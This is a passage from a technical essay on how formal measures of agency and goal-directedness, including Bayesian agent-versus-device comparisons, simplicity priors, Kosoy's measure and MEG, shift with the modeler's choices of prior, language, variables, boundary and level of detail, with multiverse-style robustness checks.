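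But a permanent goal describes this path badly. Whichever balloon the modeler picks as the goal, the triangle spends much of its time going the wrong way, and a single error rate has to apply to the whole path. So Orseau and colleagues also allowed goals to change, following Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, who had pointed out that people often switch goals midway. At step t, the agent switches with probability 1/(t + 1). One switch at step 50 reduces the path's log-probability by about 5.3 nats, mostly because of the timing and otherwise because of the choice of new goal. With this change, the agent explanation scores 30.3 and leads by 34.2 nats. The tipping-point prior is now about 700 trillion to one in favour of devices.

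Leaving goal-switching agents out is the same as giving them a prior weight of zero, which no amount of data can raise. Even if the modeler had given them only one millionth of the weight for agents, support for the agent explanation would have fallen by just 13.8 nats, and it would still have led by 20 nats. Including an unlikely hypothesis at a small weight takes little weight from the others, but leaving out the right one reduced support for the agent explanation by 62 nats here. Allowing goals to switch made little difference on the other paths Orseau and colleagues tested, so a modeler who tried only those would have seen no sign of the problem.

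The same argument applies to devices. Orseau and colleagues did not let devices switch from one rule to another, or remember more than their last move. A device that turns right at walls for thirty steps and left afterwards might explain some of what the goal-switching agent explains. Extending only one of the two classes favours it, so the 34-nat lead over the simple devices in the experiment may not hold against devices in general.

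Such a reversal does not by itself show that the measure is unreliable. In *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026) regard the prior as part of the hypothesis, so changing the prior changes the question and should change the answer. They distinguish this from a small change to a prior, which shouldn't reverse a conclusion. The triangle's two verdicts fit that distinction fairly well, because "Is this a device or something with one permanent goal?" and "Is this a device or something whose goals can change?" are different questions. It would be a mistake to report the answer to either one as the answer to "Is this an agent?"

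### Reporting a range

Robust Bayesian analysis is a general framework for these exercises. James Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines it as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) quotes one of his arguments for it, that nobody can state a prior exactly, especially in a finite amount of time. A robust analysis therefore starts from a class of priors and reports the lowest and highest posterior probabilities they produce.

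Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied a popular way to build such a class. The modeler states a base prior π₀ and a number ε for how wrong it might be, and considers every prior of the form

(1 − ε)π₀ + εq

where q, the contamination, can be any distribution at all or any from a restricted set. Extending the goals from 4 to 100 is an example. The original four keep 4% of the weight, so ε is 0.96, and the new weights can't reduce the probability of the path to less than 4% of its old value. That is the ln 25 from before.

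The same method works for the prior between agents and devices. The base prior gives agents a probability of one half. If ε is 0.2, the prior probability of an agent can range from 40% to 60%. If ε is 0.9, it can range from 5% to 95%, which includes the priors of most observers one is likely to meet. The table gives the results for ε = 0.9.

| Path and hypotheses | Agent's lead (nats) | Tipping-point prior | Probability of an agent |
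|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to magenta, 4 goals | 6.85 | 940 to 1 for devices | 98.0% to 99.99% |
| Straight to magenta, 100 goals (worst case) | 3.63 | 38 to 1 for devices | 67% to 99.9% |
| Slow route to blue | 11.49 | 98,000 to 1 for devices | 99.98% or more |
| Change of balloon, permanent goals | −27.7 | a trillion to 1 for agents | less than one in a billion |
| Change of balloon, goals may switch | 34.2 | 700 trillion to 1 for devices | all but certain |

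The last two rows are for the same path. Both ranges are extremely narrow, so both verdicts count as highly robust by the usual standard of robust analysis, yet they contradict each other. The class of priors included every plausible opinion about how common agents are, but none about whether goals can change. Berger's list of uncertain inputs, as quoted in *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025), includes the model as well as the prior. Pericchi (1998) writes in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, a review of the field, that imprecision in the model typically matters more than imprecision in the prior, and leaves model imprecision to model selection and hypothesis testing.

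A modeler has to decide which priors are reasonable, and the range of posteriors only shows the consequences of that decision. Allowing every prior doesn't help, because the prior probability of an agent then runs from 0 to 1, and so does the posterior. Pericchi notes that the class of all priors usually gives this result. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, describe a related conflict between robustness and learning. Strongly constraining how probable the models in a class make the data gives robust answers but prevents learning, and relaxing the constraint to allow learning makes the answers brittle.

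### When data swamp the prior

The prior odds enter the calculation once, while each new move can add evidence. On the slow route to the blue balloon, the agent explanation gained an average of 0.17 nats per move. If the triangle made another 66 such moves, the lead would reach about 23 nats, and the tipping point would rise from 98,000 to one to about ten billion to one. Hardly any two observers have prior odds that far apart. Weights within a class also have a limited effect. If a goal or rule has prior weight w, the log-likelihood of its class is at most ln(1/w) nats below that of the goal or rule alone, however long the path. Orseau and colleagues conclude that the bias from the prior quickly disappears as the path gets longer, but their claim is about a mixture of all computable devices, with shorter programs weighted more heavily.

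This works only if one explanation keeps predicting better than the other. In the corridor, "reach the magenta balloon" and "keep going right" predict the same moves for as long as the corridor lasts. If the path is extended from ten moves to a thousand, the odds for an agent under the uniform prior for devices rise from 6.5 to 1 to about 42,000 to 1. Under the prior that favours consistent devices, the odds for a device rise from 5 to 1 to about 120 to 1. Two observers using these priors therefore disagree more strongly after a thousand moves than after ten, though the extra moves don't show whether the triangle would turn a corner to reach the balloon. The disagreement grows because, under the uniform prior, the device explanation keeps assigning probability to irregular behaviour that never occurs, while under the other prior it assigns less probability to such behaviour than the agent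 explanation assigns to errors.

Lovric found a similar result with 5,000 observations. With the p-value held at 0.05, so that the extra observations don't make the result clearer, raising the prior's standard deviation from 0.05 to 2 increases the Bayes factor in favour of no difference from 0.62 to 20.7. Clearer results are harder to reverse. With 50 observations and a p-value of 0.003, the standard deviation would have to exceed 12.7 to reverse the result, and few people would defend a prior that wide.

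McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether comparing the two explanations can separate agents from non-agents, even in principle. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* proves that for every deterministic policy there is some combination of environment and goal for which it is the only optimal policy. If the modeler allows all such combinations, any device that follows a fixed rule has a goal that predicts its behaviour perfectly. The data then can't favour the rule over the goal, and the verdict depends entirely on the prior weights. Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem in the gridworld by allowing only four goals, all of them about reaching a balloon. Their verdicts therefore depend on a restriction chosen before seeing any data.

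Kenton and colleagues object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may count a rock that happens to block a pipe as an agent. A longer record of the same rock in the same pipe wouldn't help, but observing the rock in a wider pipe would. Similarly, the experimenter in the corridor example could move the balloon round a corner, where the rule "keep going right" and the goal "reach the magenta balloon" predict different moves. Each further corner adds evidence, and with enough corners the evidence outweighs any change to the prior.

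## Why simplicity priors do not remove the choice

The four balloons and the short-memory devices in the gridworld experiments were restrictions that the modeler chose by hand. An alternative is to admit every goal and every input-output rule that a computer can represent and, following Occam's razor, give shorter programs more weight. This prior isn't neutral either, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. More evidence doesn't remove this dependence when the question is whether a system is an agent or a device.

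### Program length and the choice of language

A *universal machine* is a computer that can imitate any other computer, given a suitable program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine print it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

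Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a prior in the 1960s. Suppose that coin tosses supply the bits of a program. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. This prior predicts well, in that for any sequence that follows a computable rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity.

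The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of machine matters. If U and V are universal machines, then for every string s

K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + c

where K_U and K_V are the complexities on the two machines and c is the length of an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. The proof is short: put the interpreter in front of the shortest program for s on V, and the result runs on U. The same argument works in the other direction, so changing the language shifts every description length by at most a constant. Researchers commonly take this as a licence to choose a machine arbitrarily, as *Law without law* (2017) explains.

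The constant can be enormous. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives the example of a machine that runs ordinary programs when the first bit is 1, but prints a particular list of a million coin tosses when its input is a single 0. An ordinary machine gives that list a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), while the modified machine gives it more than one half. Both machines are universal, so the theorem holds for them, with a constant of about a million bits.

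### A limit on the evidence for agency

For prediction, even a large constant eventually stops mattering as the record grows. The comparison between agents and devices is different. Orseau and colleagues propose Solomonoff's prior as ideal for devices if computing power is unlimited. They remark that this prior also contains an interpreter for all agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the interpreter's length to the description. The bounds below build on that remark, but Orseau and colleagues do not derive them.

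Let D be the probability of a record of T moves under all computable devices, each with weight 2^(−length). Let A be its probability under all computable goals, weighted the same way.

1. Take any agent that a computer can simulate. A device program can consist of a planner followed by the agent's goal, and it then gives the record the same probability as the agent does. If the planner takes a bits, every goal has a matching device that is a bits longer. Adding up these devices gives D ≥ 2^(−a) A.
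2. Take any deterministic device, and define a goal that pays 1 whenever the output is the one the device would give, and 0 otherwise. The only optimal behaviour is now the device's own. Suppose that turning the device into this goal takes b bits. The average over error rates gives T best moves in a row a probability of 1/(T + 1), so A ≥ 2^(−b) D/(T + 1).

Together these give

−b − log₂(T + 1) ≤ log₂(A/D) ≤ a

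With even prior odds, A/D is the posterior odds of an agent. A modeler can cover devices that behave randomly by writing the results of their coin flips into a deterministic rule, which adds another logarithmic term. These terms grow slowly. For example, log₂(T + 1) is about 10 bits after a thousand moves and about 20 after a million. The log₂(T + 1) term comes from averaging uniformly over error rates, and a modeler can remove it by putting some weight on agents that never err.

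The upper bound matters more. Whatever the triangle does, the odds for an agent can't exceed 2^a to 1, and a depends on the language. In a language where a planner takes 300 bits, the limit is too high to matter in practice. In a language with a built-in planning command that takes three bits, the odds never exceed 8 to 1, however many corners the triangle goes round to find its balloon. Moving the balloon round corners produced decisive evidence only because the competing devices could not plan.

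Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reached a related result about inferring what people want. They assume that an observer already knows everything a person would do, and wants to split that behaviour into a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions. Applied to a mouse that always goes towards the cheese, their construction gives three strange splits:

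- a planner that ignores rewards and always goes towards the cheese, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward for exactly the moves the mouse makes
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a penalty for exactly those moves

The first is effectively a device. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that all three have descriptions close to the shortest possible in any language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as finding a maximum. They also prove that reversing both the planner and the reward hardly changes the length. A simplicity prior can therefore barely distinguish a competent mouse that wants cheese from one that hates cheese and always acts against its own preferences.

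They argue, without proof, that the split most people would consider correct is longer than the strange ones because it has to record exactly how and when a person is biased. They conclude that observers need assumptions about rationality that they cannot infer from behaviour. They acknowledge that their result fails in a contrived language that encodes the correct split as a single symbol. Excluding such languages requires defining a reasonable language, which they describe as a long-standing open problem.

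### Charging for computing time

Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing Solomonoff's prior for devices with a *speed prior*, which also penalises slow programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced speed priors in 2002. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that his version gives a program p with running time t a weight of about 2^(−2|p|)/t, and proposes a variant with weight 2^(−|p|)/t. In both, doubling the running time halves the weight. A device that contains a planner is therefore penalised for all the time it spends planning, so the evidence for agency no longer has a fixed limit.

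The repair creates the opposite problem. Any device can be rewritten as an agent, and the comparison does not count the complexity of the agent's planning against it. Orseau and colleagues point out that everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by changing the weight of a goal of length ℓ from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ).

Whether this works depends on which speed prior the modeler uses. The table compares a device whose 100-bit program runs for about a million steps (2^20) with a goal that rewards exactly the device's outputs. It omits the logarithmic term and the few bits needed to turn the device into a goal.

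| Speed prior for devices | Device's weight | Goal's weight 2^(−ℓ) | Goal's weight 2^(−2ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's | 2^(−220) | agent leads by 120 bits | agent leads by 20 bits |
| Filan and colleagues' variant | 2^(−120) | agent leads by 20 bits | device leads by 80 bits |

With Schmidhuber's prior, the correction cancels the penalty for length but not the penalty for time, so the device still looks like an agent. With the variant, the correction overshoots, and the device no longer looks like an agent. Orseau and colleagues offer the factor of two only as an example, and a modeler could choose another.

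Speed priors also make the choice of language matter more. Filan and colleagues assume that one machine can simulate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. If the simulation squares the running time, a 20-bit penalty for time becomes 40 bits. The difference grows with running time, so the constant in the invariance theorem no longer bounds it.

### Machines that reverse the ranking

A simplicity prior can also affect how a measure ranks systems. *Legg–Hutter intelligence* measures competence rather than agency, but it relies on program length in the same way. A policy's score is the average reward it earns across all computable environments, with more weight on environments that have shorter programs. Rewards are scaled so that scores lie between 0 and 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, gets the highest possible score when program length is measured on the same universal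 machine used to define AIXI.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how to construct a universal prior under which AIXI scores close to zero. The new prior puts 99.9% of its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. It spreads the remaining 0.1% as the original prior did, so every computable environment still has some weight and the new prior is also universal. AIXI, still using the original prior, scores at most 0.001, while the best policies score at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some universal prior puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

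These priors look unnatural, and one reply is to allow only natural machines, for example by requiring a short interpreter in each direction between the chosen machine and a standard one. But only a very strict limit on interpreter length would exclude the machine behind Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic" prior. Under this prior, departing from some favoured policy almost certainly ends all reward, so AIXI sticks to that policy unless it expects almost no future reward from it. If the threshold is a future reward of 0.001, the dogmatic machine can run the standard machine's programs with only 10 extra bits. The interpreter in the other direction is also short if the favoured policy is simple. Leike and Hutter note that the requirement merely moves the choice to the standard machine.

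Müller looked for a way to identify natural machines without choosing a standard, based on the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. For example, the machine that stores a million coin tosses needs one bit to imitate an ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. Müller therefore studied a random walk in which each random input bit turns the current machine into another that it can imitate. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine converged, that share would measure how natural the machine was.

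Müller proved that a random walk on the set of all universal machines has no stationary distribution. The set contains an endless chain of machines in which the i-th leads to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i), so a walk that starts at the first machine has a chance of about 29% or more of never leaving the chain. The walk does have a stationary distribution on some smaller sets of machines, but somebody has to choose the set.

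Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. The strings that a machine prints are names for things, such as the possible states of a gas, and there are many ways to assign the names. If the probabilities must stay the same under every computable renaming, each string has the same probability as infinitely many others, so that probability must be zero. Renaming was harmless for a measure with a few actions, but here no prior can satisfy the requirement. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. One could still choose a language for some other reason, such as matching the observer's own knowledge and computing limits, as Orseau and colleagues mention, but that choice would not be neutral.

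### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed a measure that uses simplicity differently. It compares a policy's complexity with the complexity of the goal that explains it. For a given goal and set of beliefs about the environment, the score is

g = C(simplest policy that does at least as well) − C(goal) − B(beliefs)

Here C is complexity, and B is the number of extra bits that someone with those beliefs would expect to need to describe their observations if a simplicity prior were correct. The system's score is the highest that any combination of goal and beliefs gives it. Suppose the simplest equally good policy takes 1,500 bits, the goal 200 and the beliefs 300. The score is then 1,000. If the goal instead rewards exactly the system's own outputs, it is about as complex as the policy, and the score is around zero. Kosoy's measure therefore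 doesn't let this kind of goal make every device count as an agent.

Its first difficulty is that "the best policy for this goal, given these beliefs" is itself a short description of a policy. If C counts only program length and a program can do the planning, the score can't be much higher than the length of the planner. Kosoy's solution is to have C combine program length with the time and memory needed to run the program and the time and memory needed to prepare it, which for a trained system means training. The modeler chooses how much weight each of these gets, including whether training counts at all.

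Kosoy later defined a version that ignores computing resources, based on Solomonoff's prior. In this version, which policies have an infinite score does not depend on the choice of machine. But no computer program can follow such a policy, and the scores of actual programs still shift by a constant when the machine changes.

The belief term may also be too lenient. Beliefs could put 99.9% of their weight on an environment that punishes any departure from a memorised list of 10,000 random bits, and the other 0.1% on the simplicity prior. The penalty for these beliefs is only about 10 bits, however long the list is, so a system that just recites the list would seem to score nearly 10,000. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* describes a later version, from 2023, that relies on simplicity priors instead. This should prevent the problem, but that version requires searching over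 all utility functions and all universal machines.

Xu and Rivera avoid that search by counting a reward function as simple if it is sparse, meaning that it gives rewards in only a few states or transitions. Sparsity is easy to compute, but it depends on how the modeler divides up the states. If one of ten states has a reward and the modeler splits that state into ten finer ones, 10 of the resulting 19 states have rewards.

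### Trusting only large differences

A more modest reply is to accept the constants and ignore any difference that a change of language could explain. This can work for Kosoy's measure. If the interpreters between two languages are at most 100 bits long, each of the three terms shifts by at most about 100 bits, so a score of 1,000 stays between about 700 and 1,300. The conclusion holds across languages that are close enough to each other, but not across all possible languages.

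Under Solomonoff's prior, the agent-or-device comparison still depends on the choice of language. Whatever the behaviour, the agent hypothesis can lead the device hypothesis by at most the length of the planner, and adding a planning command to the language reduces that limit to a few bits.

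## Varying the variables, the boundary and the level of detail

Before choosing how much prior weight to give each goal, the modeler has to decide which variables the goals can refer to, where the system ends, and how finely to record its moves. Some of these choices change an agency score in a predictable direction, but the modeler has to recompute the score to find the effect of the others.

### Goals that the variables let in or leave out

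MacDermott and colleagues list the choice of variables among the limitations of MEG, their measure of goal-directedness. At one extreme, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goals about its own actions. For example, a mouse with a stiff neck that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time. It scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese but 0.69 for the goal of turning left, the same score that a mouse that always gets the cheese receives for getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues add that, for the same reason, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would reveal little.

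Keeping actions out of the target variables, the ones that goals can refer to, doesn't always solve this problem. In the mouse's small grid, the square where it ends up is effectively a copy of its move, so the stiff-necked mouse also scores 0.69 for the goal of being on the left.

At the other extreme, the modeler may leave out a variable that matters. Suppose a lamp lights one side of the grid at random, and the mouse always goes to the dark side. A modeler who records only whether the mouse eats will give it a score of 0, while one who also records the lamp can give it 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score may only mean that the set omits a relevant variable.

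### Splitting one move into several

The level of detail matters even when the extra detail is useless. Suppose the modeler records k versions of the move "right", perhaps made with different paws, and all of them have the same effect. MacDermott and colleagues don't work through this case, but the figures below follow from their formula.

Take the mouse that always gets the cheese. When the cheese is on the left, only one move reaches it, so the best predictor is certain of that move and its log-probability is 0. When the cheese is on the right, k moves are equally good. The highest-entropy predictor spreads its probability evenly over them, which gives a log-probability of −ln k whichever one the mouse uses. The average is −½ ln k. A uniform guess over all k + 1 moves has a log-probability of −ln(k + 1), so

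MEG = ln(k + 1) − ½ ln k

| Versions of "right" | Faultless mouse, goal of getting cheese | The same score divided by its upper bound, ln(k + 1) | Coin-flipping mouse, goal of being on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

As k grows, the raw score rises because the uniform guess gets worse faster than the prediction based on the goal. Dividing the score by its upper bound overcorrects, so the same mouse looks less goal-directed at larger k. A policy is certain to reach that bound only if it is the unique best policy, and duplicate moves make several policies equally good.

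The problem is worse in the last column, where a mouse that ignores the cheese and goes left or right with equal probability scores 0.55 entirely because of how the modeler listed the moves. With ten versions of "right", a uniform guess goes left only one time in eleven, so a mouse that goes left half the time appears to prefer the left.

To test for this, the modeler can merge moves that have identical effects and recompute the score. Moves that differ slightly, such as a quick step and a slow one, are harder to handle because the difference may matter to the mouse.

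### Nearby variables and distant goals

For some changes of target, MacDermott and colleagues prove which way the score can move. Suppose that the mouse's move affects its weight next week only through whether it eats the cheese today. Once the modeler knows whether it ate, its move carries no further information about its weight. Eating then separates the decision from the distant target. The theorem states that whenever a set of variables S separates the decision from a target T in this way,

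MEG for T ≤ MEG for S

The proof converts every goal about T into an equivalent goal about S. Suppose the mouse has a 90% chance of gaining weight if it eats and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A goal that assigns utility 1 to weight gain then gives every policy the same expected utility as a goal that assigns 0.9 to eating and 0.2 to not eating. Since MEG builds its predictors from expected utilities, both goals produce the same predictors. Goals about eating therefore produce every predictor that goals about weight do, so the best predictor for goals about eating is at least as good as the best one for goals about weight.

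A modeler who suspects that an agent has a distant goal therefore doesn't have to wait for the distant outcome. As MacDermott and colleagues put it, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow. But the modeler can't tell from the score which of the two the agent wants for its own sake. The argument also holds only if the decision affects next week entirely through tomorrow's variables. If the mouse can bury some cheese and the modeler doesn't record it, the guarantee is lost.

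The theorem also explains why a faultless mouse scores 0.69 for goals about eating but zero for goals about which square it ends up in. The square lies between the move and the meal, but it doesn't separate them, because the side the cheese is on affects both. If the modeler defines goals over both the square and the cheese's side, the two variables together separate the move from the meal, and the score returns to 0.69.

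More generally, adding a variable to the target set cannot lower the exact score, since all the old goals are still available. If a program outputs a lower score for the larger set, it has failed to find the best goal.

### Widening the goal

A search failure of this kind seems to have occurred in one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares between them. Wind blows it one square too far upwards with probability 0.3. The reward is +10 in a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. The researchers widened the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each version, once using the task's reward and once using the best utility function their neural network could find.

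| Goal squares | Score for the task's reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the task's reward falls by about half as the goal widens, although it rises slightly at the end. More policies do well when the goal is easier, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. The other score hardly changes, because the policy for four squares still heads for the nearest few, which fits a narrower, harder goal.

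So whether the agent becomes less goal-directed as the task gets easier depends on whether the modeler fixes the goal in advance. A large gap between the two scores, such as the 16.5 nats in the last row, is a sign that another goal describes the behaviour better than the assigned one.

In the first row, however, the gap has the wrong sign. The task's reward depends only on the agent's position, and a network of that size should be able to represent it, so the best utility function should score at least 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues note that their search can miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound. Results in that row also varied most between runs, by ±2.6 compared with about ±0.5 in the others. The small rises and falls in the last column are therefore weak evidence of any trend.

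### Finding the decisions by experiment

With MEG, the modeler specifies which variables are decisions and which are targets. Kenton and colleagues try to discover both by experiment, using their test of whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. They give every variable a *mechanism*, a second variable that sets how the first depends on its causes. In their example of the mouse on ice, one mechanism sets how often the mouse slips, another sets how often the cheese is on the right, and a third is the mouse's decision rule. The procedure has three steps.

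1. Take each pair of variables, including mechanisms, and hold everything else fixed. Vary one of the pair, and draw an arrow to the other if its distribution changes.
2. For each arrow between two mechanisms, run two further tests. Stop the variable at the start of the arrow from affecting anything else, and see whether the response survives. Then stop the responding variable from affecting anything, and see whether the response disappears. If both happen, mark the arrow as terminal.
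3. Wherever a terminal arrow ends, label the variable a decision. Wherever one begins, label the variable a goal. Decisions and goals that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, a mouse that knows this will aim away from the cheese, so its decision rule responds to the slipping mechanism. But if the experimenter makes eating independent of the mouse's position, the mouse no longer has a reason to account for slipping, which shows that position is only a means. The response to the cheese's location passes both tests, so the algorithm labels eating as the goal.

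Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct decisions and goals under five assumptions. Among other things, the agents must always choose optimally, and the experimenter must be able to change each mechanism in a way the agents can learn about, but real mice wouldn't meet these conditions for long.

The labels also depend on which variables the modeler includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Their example has three variables: a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its reading is correct. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is the goal, while the thermometer is neither. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeler leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if the modeler leaves out whether the reading is correct. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions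 reasonable.

If a model omits the real goal, the algorithm labels the goal's immediate causes as goals instead. Likewise, it labels the immediate effects of a missing decision as decisions. If the model of the mouse leaves out eating, for example, the algorithm will identify being in a particular position as the mouse's goal. The modeler can check a supposed goal by adding a variable that it affects and rerunning the algorithm. If the goal label moves to the new variable, the supposed goal was only a means.

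The level of detail can also change the number of agents. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model contains two agents, with the actor following the critic's advice and the critic aiming to make that advice accurate. A coarser model contains only one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate, but they reject a plausible-looking diagram in which only the critic is an agent. An analyst using that diagram would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

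### Moving the boundary

In reinforcement learning, the boundary between agent and environment is often a matter of convention. A program that plays a video game may shrink each screen image before processing it, and a researcher can count this step as part of the agent or part of the environment without changing how the program plays.

Jiang uses a very small example to show how much the theory can change. There are two equally common situations and only one possible action, which pays 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The learner can't tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 in both. If the researcher leaves the distinction out of the description, there is a single situation in which the action pays 1 or 0 at random. The learner's data, behavior and average reward of 0.5 are the same under both descriptions, but a standard analysis guarantees an average reward of 0.5 under the description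 with one situation and only −0.5 under the description with two.

According to Jiang, the expected reward of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary, but the optimal policy and its value do. In the most extreme case, the researcher counts all the random numbers a simulation will use as part of its visible state. An optimal agent could then foresee every random outcome, and any real player would look incompetent by comparison. Any agency measure that compares a system with the best possible behaviour can have the same problem. Abel and colleagues cite this result and the dependence on variables in *Discovering Agents* to argue that agency is relative to a frame.

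The MEG score of the mouse also depends on whether its nose counts as part of it. Suppose the nose points to the wrong side one time in five and the mouse always goes where it points. If the nose is part of the mouse, the mouse receives the cheese's true position and reaches it 80% of the time, which scores 0.19. If the nose is part of the environment, the mouse receives an unreliable signal and makes the best possible use of it, which scores 0.69. The mouse reaches the cheese equally often in both cases, but the nose's errors lower the score only when the nose is counted as part of the mouse.

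Jiang's alternative analysis gives a guarantee of 0.5 under both descriptions. It uses only the learner's own predictions, averaged over data the learner could naturally encounter. Jiang doesn't recommend insisting on such analyses everywhere, though. For agency, insisting on one answer could hide useful information, since "How well does this animal pursue cheese?" and "How well does its brain use information from its nose?" are both sensible questions.

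### Running every combination

Varying one setting at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination, so a thorough check runs all the combinations.

1. For each of the modeler's choices, list the defensible settings and give a reason for each.
2. Form every combination, and remove any that contradict themselves.
3. Compute the score and the verdict for each remaining combination.
4. Report the whole spread, and show which choices account for it.

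Combining three boundaries, three target sets, two levels of detail and three priors gives 54 runs. If one of the priors favours goals about food and one of the target sets contains no food, the six runs that combine them make no sense, which leaves 48. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide to such methods for several disciplines, allows running a sample of the combinations when there are too many to run them all.

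The procedure comes from statistics. Steegen et al. (2016) call it a multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency* and demonstrate it on survey data from Durante, Rae and Griskevicius. The original analysis had found that the effect of fertility on women's religiosity depended on whether they were single or in a relationship (p = 0.012 in the first of two surveys). But Durante et al. had made several choices when preparing the data, such as which days of the cycle to count as fertile and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. found 180 combinations of reasonable choices and dropped 60 as inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a p-value below 0.05.

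In the second survey, 88 of 210 combinations did. A grid of all the results showed that the outcome depended mainly on how the researchers defined fertile days and whom they counted as single, while the rules for excluding people made little difference. Relationship status was hard to classify because one answer option, "dating or involved with only one partner", was ambiguous. Steegen et al. point out that a clearer question would have cut the first survey's analyses from 120 to 40. They call this deflating the multiverse. It is arguably the most useful part of the exercise because it shows researchers what to measure better.

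We can do the same for the mouse with the unreliable nose. MEG needs no prior over goals, so two boundaries, two levels of detail and three target sets give twelve runs. The scores below are in nats, and all follow from the formula for MEG.

| Boundary and recorded moves | Whether it eats | Its square | Its square and the cheese's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose inside, 2 moves | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
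| Nose inside, 11 moves | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Nose outside, 2 moves | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Nose outside, 11 moves | 1.25 | 0.55 | 1.25 |

The scores range from 0 to 1.25, but much of the spread has known causes. The rows with eleven moves contain only duplicates of "right", so the modeler should drop them. The zeros come from a target set that can't express the goal of getting cheese. With two moves, the first and last columns are identical, so one is redundant. The remaining scores, 0.19 and 0.69, differ only because of the nose. An experimenter can test the nose separately, or report both scores and explain what each one measures.

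The table also shows how easily a count of agreeing runs can mislead. With two moves, four of the six runs give a score above zero. Suppose the modeler also tries every number of versions of "right" from two to ten. This adds 54 runs, all with scores above zero, and raises the share from 67% to 97% without adding any information about the mouse.

*Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) describes a related method that guards against this by restricting the list to analyses that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and non-redundant. The method then displays the alternative results in a graph. The rule against redundancy excludes the duplicate moves, but somebody still has to judge which analyses are justified.

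Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, think that researchers often make this judgement too casually. If a multiverse treats a choice as arbitrary when it is not, indefensible settings can inflate the count in favour of a verdict, as the duplicates do, or make a sound result look fragile, as the zeros do. Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore distinguish decisions whose options are equivalent in principle, decisions whose options are not, and decisions where nobody knows whether they are. They recommend treating a multiverse analysis as exploratory when equivalence is in doubt. The two positions of the nose are not equivalent options, so averaging their scores would answer neither question.

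A modeler who wants a particular verdict can also choose the list of options to produce it. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) notes that researchers can still add or omit paths selectively, and proposes collecting the options from a crowd. For an agency measure, several people could propose boundaries and target variables before anyone computes a score. This would make a slanted list less likely, but a goal that none of them thought of would still be missing from every run.

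## Coarse-graining and causal emergence: testing an abstraction score

So far, the modeler has varied the level of detail while scoring a system. Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence instead scores the levels themselves, and a coarse-grained description can score higher than the detailed one. To score a description, the modeler must decide how often to set the system to each of its states, and in a standard example that decision accounts for the whole result.

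### A system with four states

The score in the original theory, which gives every state equal weight, is called *effective information* (EI). Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced it in 2003. As a formula, it is

EI = H(next state) − average H(next state | state set)

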